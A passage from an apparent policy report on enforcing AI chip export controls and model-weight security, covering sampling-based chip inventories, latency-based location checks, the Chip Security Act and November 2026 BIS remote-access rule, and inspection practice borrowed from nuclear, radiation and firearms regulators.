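The formula comes from setting the probability that the sample misses every gap equal to 1 − p and solving for n. A sample of n chips misses one particular gap with probability 1 − n/N, and it misses all d gaps with a probability of roughly (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d. Subtracting (d − 1)/2 from N corrects for the fact that no two gaps can be in the same place on the list.

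If 750 chips are missing from a fleet of 100,000, inspectors need to check about 400 chips at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (99,625.5 × (1 − 0.05^(1/750))). About 750 Nvidia H100s are enough to reach the threshold in the November 2026 export rule described below. The table shows how the sample size changes with the size of the fleet and the number of chips missing.

| Chips on the list | Chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
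|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 95,000 |
| 100,000 | 8 | about 31,200 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 2,950 |
| 100,000 | 750 | about 400 |
| 10,000 | 750 | about 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 750 | about 4,000 |

At one chip a minute, an inspector could check 400 chips in less than seven hours, but 95,000 would take about 66 days without a break. A regulator that wants to detect a single missing chip therefore needs an automatic count. Random visits are enough to detect thefts that would significantly increase a rival's computing capacity.

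The calculation assumes that the inspector picks individual chips at random. Inspectors may be inclined to read all eight chips in each server they open, but a thief would probably take whole servers, so the eight readings reveal little more than one. If 94 of 12,500 servers are missing, reading all 400 chips in 50 servers gives only about a 31% chance of noticing. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to visit about 390 servers, though reading one chip in each would be enough.

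The list of chips must also be accurate. If the operator writes it and leaves out 750 chips, the inspector can check every entry without finding the omission. The inspector should instead draw the sample from the manufacturer's and exporter's sales records, updated with later transfers. Chips removed for repair also need to be tracked, because an operator could report diverted chips as failed. If 1% of a 100,000-chip fleet fails in a year, the inspector should match each of those 1,000 chips to a manufacturer's receipt or a certificate of destruction.

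### Finding a chip by signal delay

Governments could also check a chip's location between visits by sending it a message and timing the reply. A server in a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key installed at the factory and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and the time taken. Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply have together travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server.

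For a server in Singapore, such a reply rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would allow for radio links and newer fibres, in which signals travel close to the speed of light. The maximum distance would then be 1,500 km, which still rules out Hong Kong.

The operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is close, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. A chip 300 km away might take 30 milliseconds to reply if the network is busy or the cable takes a long route, and a chip in China could reply in the same time. The verifier needs servers near every major data centre to reduce this uncertainty. Even then, the method works poorly near borders. If a server in Hanoi gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip could still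 be up to 200 km away, and parts of China are within that distance.

Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can also cheat the test by putting the key in another machine near the server. The real chip can then be anywhere. Forwarding the server's message to a smuggled chip in China doesn't work, because the extra distance delays the reply.

The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The verifier then learns only that the chip has stopped replying, which also happens when a chip breaks or sits in a warehouse. A disconnected chip could still do useful work on an isolated network. Some honest operators would also have trouble replying, because the SL5 draft would keep the most sensitive weights on isolated networks. Signals are most useful for narrowing the search. If 99,000 of 100,000 chips reply quickly, the inspector can spend the visit looking for the other 1,000.

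### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a way to verify their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination.

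The bill, often described as a chip-tracking law, lets Commerce choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations or location signals. Commerce could therefore settle for company attestations.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. The basic timing method is simple enough that Foster's account is believable, but the association's doubts seem more reasonable for a system that would have to resist a well-funded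 smuggler.

A separate objection is that new export rules could drive customers to Chinese chips, as a former congressman argued in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He cited the strict satellite controls of 1998, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. Location checks seem less likely than a ban to drive customers away, since an honest buyer could still get the chips. But buyers may dislike hardware that reports to a US company or government.

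The Senate has put the bill into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The Senate version also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, said he would work to keep the provisions, while the administration had not endorsed them. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering the measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%.

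Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Because this is a company policy, Nvidia can decide which providers to include and whether to tell the government about failed verifications.

### Megaspeed and rented chips

A company that isn't allowed to buy a chip may still be able to use it remotely, even if the chip stays where its exporter sent it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this became common. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve that demand.

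The best-known dispute concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Bloomberg estimate, based on trade records, that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, and a report that it rented much of this to the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed is also accused of helping provide restricted chips to China. It denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but had not charged it when the Commerce Department blacklisted it in November 2026.

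US authorities took a long time to act. In a joint statement quoted in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said they had opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes, did not say that a diversion had occurred.

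Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's purchases because it omits a designation that extends controls to certain foreign-made chips. But *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. In either case, the listing mainly restricts new supplies and doesn't establish where Megaspeed's existing chips are.

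An honest inventory of Megaspeed's data centres could help settle whether the company had moved chips to China, because the count would come up short if it had. It would not show whether Megaspeed had rented chips to Alibaba, since rented chips would still be in place. In October 2025, Nvidia said its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud of a kind that US rules allowed. Even if true, that statement does not establish who Megaspeed's customers were.

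### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to stop companies from using rentals to get around its export controls. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to foreign companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

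The threshold is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings.

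The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The check has to go beyond direct customers, because a licence may also be necessary if a Singaporean company uses rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

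The duties continue after delivery. An operator that later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company needs a licence, even for chips it already has. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even if the operator wasn't involved in the original sale. Operators already providing such access have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

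The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report those shipments to BIS every month. These reports won't show how anyone uses the chips after delivery. For other recipients, BIS could make usage reports a condition of the licence.

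BIS's authority over chip rentals may be challenged in court. BIS earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests the agency once thought it needed new legislation. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and operators who relied on the old guidance could reasonably object.

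The same rule repealed a programme that was closer to approval followed by inspection. From October 2024, BIS could validate a foreign data centre in advance so that it could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS might ask applicants for details of their customers and security, and the host government had to promise that the technology would be safe. Validated companies also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) described baseline security duties due to begin in January 2026, but the administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing them.

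The November rule replaces this with licences and paperwork about customers. It reaches far more data centres than a voluntary programme would, but creates no routine inspections. BIS also removed the export control on the weights of advanced closed models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so it lost one possible basis for checking how a foreign data centre protects weights.

### Usage records and workload checks

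To enforce a limit on rented computing power, an inspector needs records of who used how many chips and when. Suppose five companies each rent 200 H100s from the same data centre. Each company's chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3.2 million, well under the limit. If the same Chinese parent owns all five companies, their combined TPP is about 15.8 million and the data centre needs a licence. An inspector could find this by comparing rental records with ownership documents and payments, but not by counting chips alone.

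As with records of weights, the inspector should check the operator's records against outside evidence. For example, 750 H100s running at full power use about 525 kilowatts before cooling, so a power bill could show that chips listed as idle were in use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of AI chips. The inspector can't identify the customer from power figures, though, and payment records may not help, because a front company can pay its bills from a bank account in its own name.

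A workload check tests what the chips are running. This would help BIS enforce an exemption in the November rule for computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content. The operator must report the customer and the amount of computing power, but without checking the workload, BIS cannot tell whether an online shop is using 2,000 chips to recommend shoes or to train a language model.

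*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check large training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights it was processing, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips, then repeat parts of the training to see whether the results matched. To hide a large run, a developer would have to keep many chips out of the sample or falsify their logs. Shavit designed the method to detect training above an agreed limit, so it is less useful against a customer who rents chips to run a finished model.

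Later researchers have worked on that gap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes how a verifier can recompute a sample of answers to check that they came from the declared model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose adding devices outside the chip to monitor its network traffic, so that the verifier doesn't have to rely on the chip alone. They caution that many of the necessary technologies don't yet exist or still need serious testing.

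BIS could ask for usage records now, because cloud companies already keep them to bill their customers. It could limit the more intrusive workload checks to customers who claim the recommender exemption or whose ownership remains unclear.

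## How often to inspect and how much warning to give

An inspection shows the state of a site on the day of the visit. The next morning someone can switch off an alarm or make an unlisted copy of the weights, and the inspector won't know until the next visit. Nuclear inspectors set the time between visits mainly by how fast the material could be made into a weapon. The US regulator of radioactive sources sets it by how hazardous the source is. For guns and explosives, Congress has written numerical rules on inspection frequency into law.

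### Nuclear material

The IAEA starts from the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume a well-prepared state that already has the factories, has tested the process and has assembled the rest of the device. An older edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the matching goals for detecting a sudden diversion:

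| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule behind the table, that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The two don't match for metal, since a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. The IAEA may also accept longer gaps between inspections in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

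Outsiders have trouble finding out whether the IAEA meets these goals. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, complained that the agency still set timeliness goals but no longer published the results in its yearly safeguards report.

### Radioactive sources

The NRC gives every licence for radioactive material a priority number equal to the number of years between routine inspections. Its *Program Code Descriptions and Inspection Priorities* (2026) assigns yearly visits to companies that take radiography sources to temporary job sites, for example to photograph welds. Companies that do the same work at a fixed location get a visit every two years, and users of industrial gauges every five. For the lowest-risk devices, the NRC may just make contact remotely every five years.

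Inspection frequency can depend on shielding as well as the amount of material. Inspectors visit an irradiator with more than 10,000 curies every five years if it is self-shielded, but they visit most other irradiators of that size every two years. An AI regulator could similarly visit a site that stores weights on an isolated network less often than one that serves the same model to the public.

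NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2800* (2023) lets staff adjust these intervals by moving the next visit up after a serious violation or a run of minor ones. Staff can postpone the visit for a licensee that has performed well, but only if they have watched its riskiest work, its last two inspections led to no serious enforcement action, and its senior management and radiation safety staff have been stable. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that had just replaced its security chief would go back to the normal schedule.

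The NRC doesn't count a yearly inspection as overdue unless it starts more than six months late, so 18 months may pass between visits to a company in the highest-risk group.

### Firearms and explosives

Since 1986, Congress has allowed ATF only one routine check of a gun dealer's records and stock in any 12 months without a warrant, although ATF can return to trace a gun in a criminal investigation. For explosives licensees, Congress instead set a minimum in a 2002 law, which requires ATF to inspect them at least once every three years.

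In practice, ATF inspects dealers far less often than the maximum allows. According to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, the bureau made 8,472 firearms compliance inspections that year and had 127,739 active firearms licensees. Inspections therefore equaled 6.6% of licensees, or 10.9% excluding the 49,984 licensed collectors. At that rate, ATF would need about nine years to visit all 77,755 remaining dealers, manufacturers and importers once.

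ATF aims to visit each gun dealer every three years but inspected 11% of them in 2023, according to the gun-control group Everytown. Meeting that goal would take about 25,900 inspections a year, three times as many as ATF does now. Its 722 inspectors completed roughly 23,900 assignments of all kinds in 2025, or 33 each. At that pace, the extra 17,400 inspections would require about 530 more inspectors, and probably more if a dealer inspection takes longer than the average assignment.

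The number of ATF inspectors has been falling. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) lists 857, so the bureau lost 135 in a year. The Smoking Gun's *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities* links that loss to a drop of 1,224 in dealer inspections. The administration then asked Congress for a much larger cut in fiscal 2026. Bearing Arms' *ATF Budget Good News for Gun Store Owners?* (2025) quotes the plan to eliminate 541 inspectors. The Justice Department expected this to reduce ATF's capacity to regulate the firearms and explosives industries by about 40%.

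The shortage of inspections dates back to at least 2013, when Security Magazine's *ATF is Behind on Inspecting Licensed Gun Dealers* reported that the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) had found that about 58% of dealers had not been inspected in five years. An agency that can visit so few dealers has to choose them well. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' Risk-Based Inspection* (2023) recommended that ATF regularly compare its risk indicators with inspection results to see whether its field offices were finding the high-risk dealers. DOJ OIG still listed that recommendation as open in February 2024.

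ATF does much better with explosives. In 2025 it made 3,304 compliance inspections for 8,955 licensees, or 36.9%, slightly more than the third it needs each year to meet the legal minimum. Some licensees may not have been inspected on time, since ATF may have visited others twice. Still, ATF made enough visits to meet the requirement Congress set, even though it fell far short of a goal it had set for itself. Part of the reason is probably that there are few explosives licensees, whereas ATF would have needed hundreds more inspectors to meet a legal minimum for gun dealers.

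Approvals and inspections also draw on the same staff. In 2025, ATF made 8,562 inspections of applicants for firearms licences, slightly more than the number of compliance inspections it made of existing licensees. An AI regulator under pressure to approve new models quickly could easily end up with the same balance, or a worse one.

### How long a lapse goes unnoticed

Suppose a security lapse begins at a random moment, visits take place every T months, and each visit finds the lapse with probability p. The next visit is on average T/2 months away. Finding the lapse takes 1/p visits on average, so the inspector needs a further 1/p − 1 intervals after that first visit. The average time to discovery is therefore:

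T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Visits | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Quarterly | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Yearly | 6 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| Every three years | 18 months | 54 months | 126 months |

Thorough visits do more to shorten lapses than frequent ones. If a yearly visit finds half of all lapses, the average lapse lasts 18 months. Doubling the number of visits would reduce this to 9 months, while yearly visits that found every lapse would reduce it to 6. So a regulator with a fixed budget should make sure its inspectors have the time and skill to find lapses before adding visits.

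The formula treats each visit as an independent chance to detect a lapse. If inspectors follow the same checklist each time, they may miss the same lapse each time, and detection could take far longer than the table shows. Inspectors should therefore vary the systems they test and the staff they interview.

Short lapses can also begin and end between visits. A yearly visit has a 2% chance of falling within a lapse that lasts one week, so the inspector has to rely on logs to find lapses that short. At Anthropic, contractor exchanges went without bioweapon filters for eleven months, so a yearly inspection would probably have fallen within that period, and a quarterly one certainly would have. The inspector would still have had to think to check the contractors' accounts.

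### Fixed and random dates

Inspectors who visit quarterly on fixed dates and miss nothing find a lapse after 1.5 months on average. If they instead visit at random, with every day equally likely and an average of four visits a year, the average wait doubles to 3 months. This is because random dates leave some long gaps, and a lapse is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. There is also about a 2% chance that a year passes without a visit.

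Fixed dates are therefore better for honest mistakes. But a company that wants to break a rule for a month can start the day after a fixed visit and face no risk of inspection. With random visits, it faces a 28% chance of an inspection during that month, whenever it starts.

Mathematicians have studied this kind of contest, called an inspection game, since the early days of arms control. Suppose a company can save $1 million by suspending a two-person rule for a month but would lose $20 million if an inspector caught it, and a visit has a 50% chance of revealing the violation. If visits are random and the chance of one that month is 28%, the expected loss is 28% × 50% × $20 million, or about $2.8 million, so the company does better to comply. If the regulator makes the same number of visits on a fixed schedule, the expected loss is zero in any month without a visit.

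The same reasoning explains why a regulator can't stop inspecting once everybody complies. If it does, breaking the rule becomes profitable again. In the stable outcome, the regulator keeps visiting at unpredictable times, just often enough to make violations unprofitable. The budget for visits that find nothing can be hard to defend, so a legal minimum frequency helps the regulator promise credibly that visits will continue.

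A limit on how often inspectors can visit has the opposite effect. After a routine inspection, a gun dealer knows that ATF can't inspect again for a year without a warrant or a link to a crime. The dealer can then relax, even if ATF chose the inspection date at random.

A regulator could find problems quickly and still keep its visits unpredictable by making one visit in each quarter on a random date. If each visit found every problem, the average time to discovery would be 1.75 months, only about a week longer than with fixed dates, and no gap between visits could exceed six months. A company visited early in the quarter would know it was safe from another inspection until the quarter ended, so the regulator should keep a few extra visits in reserve.

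Random inspection dates deter only people who weigh the risk of an inspection. They have no effect on an administrator who forgets to close an account, and very little on a foreign spy, who doesn't care whether the company is fined. But they affect the managers who decide whether to spend money on the controls that would stop the spy.

### How much warning to give

Announced visits have their uses. The NRC normally carries out its first inspection within 12 months of issuing a licence. It announces this inspection, and staff use the contact to explain the rules. It also usually announces visits to see rare and dangerous work, such as replacing a large radiation source in medical equipment, because inspectors might otherwise arrive on the wrong day. An inspector who wants to watch an AI company move weights to a new data centre would also have to arrange the date.

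Notice also gives a company time to hide or fix violations before the inspection. The IAEA warns that a state might borrow nuclear material from another plant during an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Borrowing AI chips would not work well if the inspector checks their signed identities, since a borrowed chip has the wrong one. With weights, a company would instead remove the copies it should not have. Employees could also revoke old accounts and go back to following the two-person rule for a week.

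A short-notice visit gives the holder a few hours' or a day's warning. Under its model agreement, the IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may make some routine inspections without notice. A day is enough time for a company to find escorts and call in the right engineer. The company could also easily delete a file in that time, though it could not rebuild a badly designed server room.

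Nuclear inspectors have a way to detect last-minute changes that would also work well for AI companies. At some uranium fuel plants, the operator regularly files details of its stock in an electronic "mailbox" before it knows whether inspectors are coming. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the stock with the filing. Similarly, an AI developer could send the regulator a hash of its copy register and access logs every night. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents of these records, but if the company altered them after hearing of a visit, they would no longer match it.

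Routine NRC inspections are normally unannounced, though an inspector may phone ahead to avoid a wasted trip. When a company works at a temporary site, the inspector can arrange the visit with the company's customer and ask the customer not to tell the company. An AI inspector could do the same with a cloud provider that hosts a developer's weights. But the cloud provider does business with the developer, so the law should make it an offence to warn the developer.

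A company can still undermine a surprise visit by keeping the inspector at reception while staff clean up, or by saying that the only person with the right access is on holiday. The NRC does not count an inspection as done if nobody from the company is available to help. For AI, the approval could require a trained deputy on every shift and set a maximum time between the inspector's arrival and entry to the server room. Once the inspector arrives, the company should also have to preserve its logs. If a company in the United States refuses entry, the inspector may need a warrant.

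Other inspections follow an event. At the NRC, incident inspections take precedence over the routine programme, and ATF made 495 inspections in 2025 after thefts or losses of firearms. The easiest way to avoid such an inspection is not to report the event, so inspectors need other sources, especially employees. The NRC tells its inspectors to look for signs that staff are afraid to raise concerns, such as an unexplained change in the number of complaints, and not to mention allegations in the inspection records.

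### Why weights need continuous monitoring

If a regulator applied the IAEA's reasoning to weights, it would have to inspect every few hours. Daily inspections would usually come too late, because a thief can copy a large model within a few hours and then needs almost no time to make it usable.

A visit can confirm that the controls against copying work and that the company has continuous monitoring, meaning automatic systems that check the outgoing data, the release of keys and the software on the chips. Mitch and colleagues propose an industry-run certification scheme that includes both continuous monitoring and periodic audits by outside assessors. The IAEA also combines the two methods, and some states allow its equipment to transmit data from their plants between visits.

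An egress limit gives the monitors time to work. The limit is low enough if:

smallest useful copy ÷ daily limit > days to notice + days to respond

If the smallest useful copy is 100 GB and the limit on outgoing data is 10 GB a day, a thief needs ten days. A security team that reviews unusual traffic once a week and can shut a connection within two days would stop the theft by day nine, provided the review recognises it. A monthly review would probably find the theft only after it was complete. The inspector should check both whether the meter is accurate and how often somebody reviews its data.

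Monitors can fail too, and the discovery-time formula also applies to those failures. If a traffic meter stopped working and only a yearly inspection could reveal it, the failure would go unnoticed for six months on average, even if every inspection caught it. To find out sooner, the company could have the meter send a short signed message every hour to a team that doesn't run the meter, reporting the total outgoing data and the number of keys released. A missing message would raise an alarm within about an hour. To test the alarm, the inspector could unplug the meter during a visit and time how long it takes for someone to call.

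The regulator could receive these messages too, but probably shouldn't receive everything. If a developer's systems log 10 million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000, somebody has to review 100 false alarms every day. A complete copy of the logs would also help a spy who broke into the regulator learn how the developer's systems are laid out. It seems reasonable to share hourly totals, reports of missing messages, and alarms that the company can't explain within a day.

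### What should trigger a visit to an AI company

If a company reports nothing, only a set schedule will trigger an inspection. For the most capable models, one visit a quarter on a random date seems a sensible start, with longer gaps for companies that do well in inspections and hold less dangerous models. The first visit should come much sooner than the NRC's 12 months, because a developer may have replaced the approved model within that time.

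The regulator can easily notice new models once they are on sale, but developers release them often. Fable 5.1 came out about three months after Fable 5. If every version led to a full inspection, inspectors would spend much of their time on small updates, and a developer might delay a useful security fix to avoid a visit. When a licence changes hands, the NRC skips the usual first inspection of the new holder unless something important has changed, such as a new facility, many more authorised users or a substantial increase in the material held. Similarly, a new AI model could lead to a visit if it needs a higher security level, uses a different storage system or gives many more people access. The regulator would also need to hear about models that a company uses only internally, because they have no public release.

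Inspectors should visit a new site before the weights arrive. The NRC does this for larger quantities of radioactive material, reviewing security on site before it grants the licence. For routine inspections of a licensee with many locations, it visits only a sample, such as three out of ten, and gives priority to new ones. Sampling is less suitable for weights. Each location with radioactive material has its own sources, but every data centre that serves a model has the same weights, so a thief can steal them from whichever data centre is least secure. Inspectors should therefore visit every site at least once and use sampling only for repeat visits.

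Incidents, including near misses, should come before everything else. An inspector may learn more about the controls from a failed attempt to export weights than from a year without incidents. The regulator should see the logs within hours, remotely if necessary, and send inspectors while staff still remember what happened. As at the NRC, a narrow incident inspection shouldn't replace the next routine one. Otherwise a company could report something minor to postpone a full visit.

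This schedule would need far fewer inspectors than ATF had in 2025. Suppose 12 developers have ten sites each and inspectors visit every site four times a year. If each of the 480 visits takes four inspectors a week, the regulator needs about 43 inspectors who each work 45 weeks a year, which is about 6% of ATF's 2025 number. They would be expensive to hire because AI companies want people with the same skills.

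## Testing security by simulated attack

Even if every control in a company's security plan works when tested, an inspector may not know whether together they would stop a thief, who would look for gaps such as a door without an alarm. In a simulated attack, a team with permission (a "red team") tries to reach a target while the defenders try to stop it. The NRC has staged such attacks at US nuclear plants since 1991. According to the NRC, they still expose weaknesses that security plans don't show. For example, inspectors have advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other.

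### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

In 2005, Congress made these exercises mandatory. The U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* section requires the NRC to assess at least every three years whether a plant's private guards can defend it. The assessment must include "force-on-force" exercises, and the NRC must deal with conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

The guards only have to be able to defeat an assumed attacker, called the "design basis threat", whose characteristics, equipment and tactics the NRC defines. At a power reactor, this attacker wants to cause a release of radiation. At the two US fuel plants that handle large amounts of highly enriched uranium, the attacker may also want to steal the uranium, which is closer to the problem of protecting model weights.

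An inspection takes two weeks on site. In the first week, inspectors tour the plant, study its defences and play through attacks on a model of the site. They then write a scenario aimed at possible weak points, with help from military special operations advisers. During the two-week break that follows, the mock attackers rehearse, and the company can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the assumed attacker's abilities. In the second week on site, the attackers try to reach the plant's safety equipment, using laser gear and blanks instead of live weapons. A separate shift of guards continues to protect the plant from real attackers.

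The attackers' goal is to simulate destroying a complete "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025:

| Rating | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
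| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set before the guards stopped them | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A problem with the exercise made the result unreliable | 0 |

The NRC held these 33 exercises during 18 inspections. Bad weather stopped two more exercises, and a lapse in government funding stopped another. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

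The NRC graded all eight failures "Green", its lowest level of significance. This seems lenient, since a real attack with the same outcome would probably have damaged the reactor's fuel. But the plant must correct the weakness, and the result of an exercise can differ from that of a real fight.

The results were much worse in the 1990s. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants and 27 had failed, even though the owners had strengthened their security for the tests, according to Lyman (2026) in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the plants have improved significantly since then. He puts the current failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants tested each year, which roughly matches the NRC's figures.

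### Advance notice and the assumed attacker

The NRC tells nuclear plants in advance when an exercise will take place. According to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, it does so for safety and logistics, and because the plant needs two sets of guards. These are good reasons when armed people will be staging a fight at a working reactor, but advance notice means the result shows only how well a prepared shift performs.

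Critics also object to the kind of attacker the tests assume. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some wanted the NRC to assume several coordinated teams. The Congressional Research Service (2008) records the NRC's position that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to stop every kind of attack, for example one from the air. That is a fair limit on what a company must do, but somebody else then has to deal with the remaining danger.

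The NRC changed its draft description of the attacker after hearing from the industry. In 2006, *Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC appeared to have based the changes on what companies thought they could defend against rather than on the threat itself. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. To avoid such doubts, GAO recommended explicit criteria for deciding which attacks a private guard force should have to stop. The NRC's revised rule of 2007 added cyberattacks.

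In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC addresses whether any exercise could fully prepare a plant for terrorists. It answers that a good security programme should prepare a plant for an attack equivalent to the design basis threat, which is the attacker the exercises assume. It does not claim that its exercises prepare a plant for anything worse.

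### Letting plants run their own tests

The NRC is now giving the plants more control. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed two exercises per inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only one narrow kind of attack. They also proposed letting companies write the detailed scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and no longer labelling exercises effective or ineffective. They argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning.

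In April 2026, the commissioners accepted the last two proposals but kept one NRC-run exercise per inspection. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) also goes further than the staff had proposed. After the current three-year cycle, it limits the NRC to observing a single exercise that the company runs itself. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) describes this as phasing out the NRC-led drills by 2028.

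The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the wider overhaul as a way to focus on the most important security issues with about half the resources. But letting the company write the scenarios would contribute little to that saving. NRC staff estimate that it would reduce an inspection with two exercises, held once every three years, from 208 staff hours to 144.

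Lyman calls the decision to end NRC-run exercises legally dubious and argues that companies will be able to bias the tests in their own favour. His concern about independence seems justified. To guard against conflicts of interest, the NRC has relied on independent mock attackers, standardised equipment and scenarios that it writes itself, but it uses none of these when it observes a company's own exercise. Even now, the industry manages the teams of mock attackers, though NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise them.

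An AI regulator could let developers run practice attacks as often as they like, but it should control the tests it relies on. A company that chooses the target, the attackers and the date can avoid its own weak points without cheating.

### Invented companies and real licences

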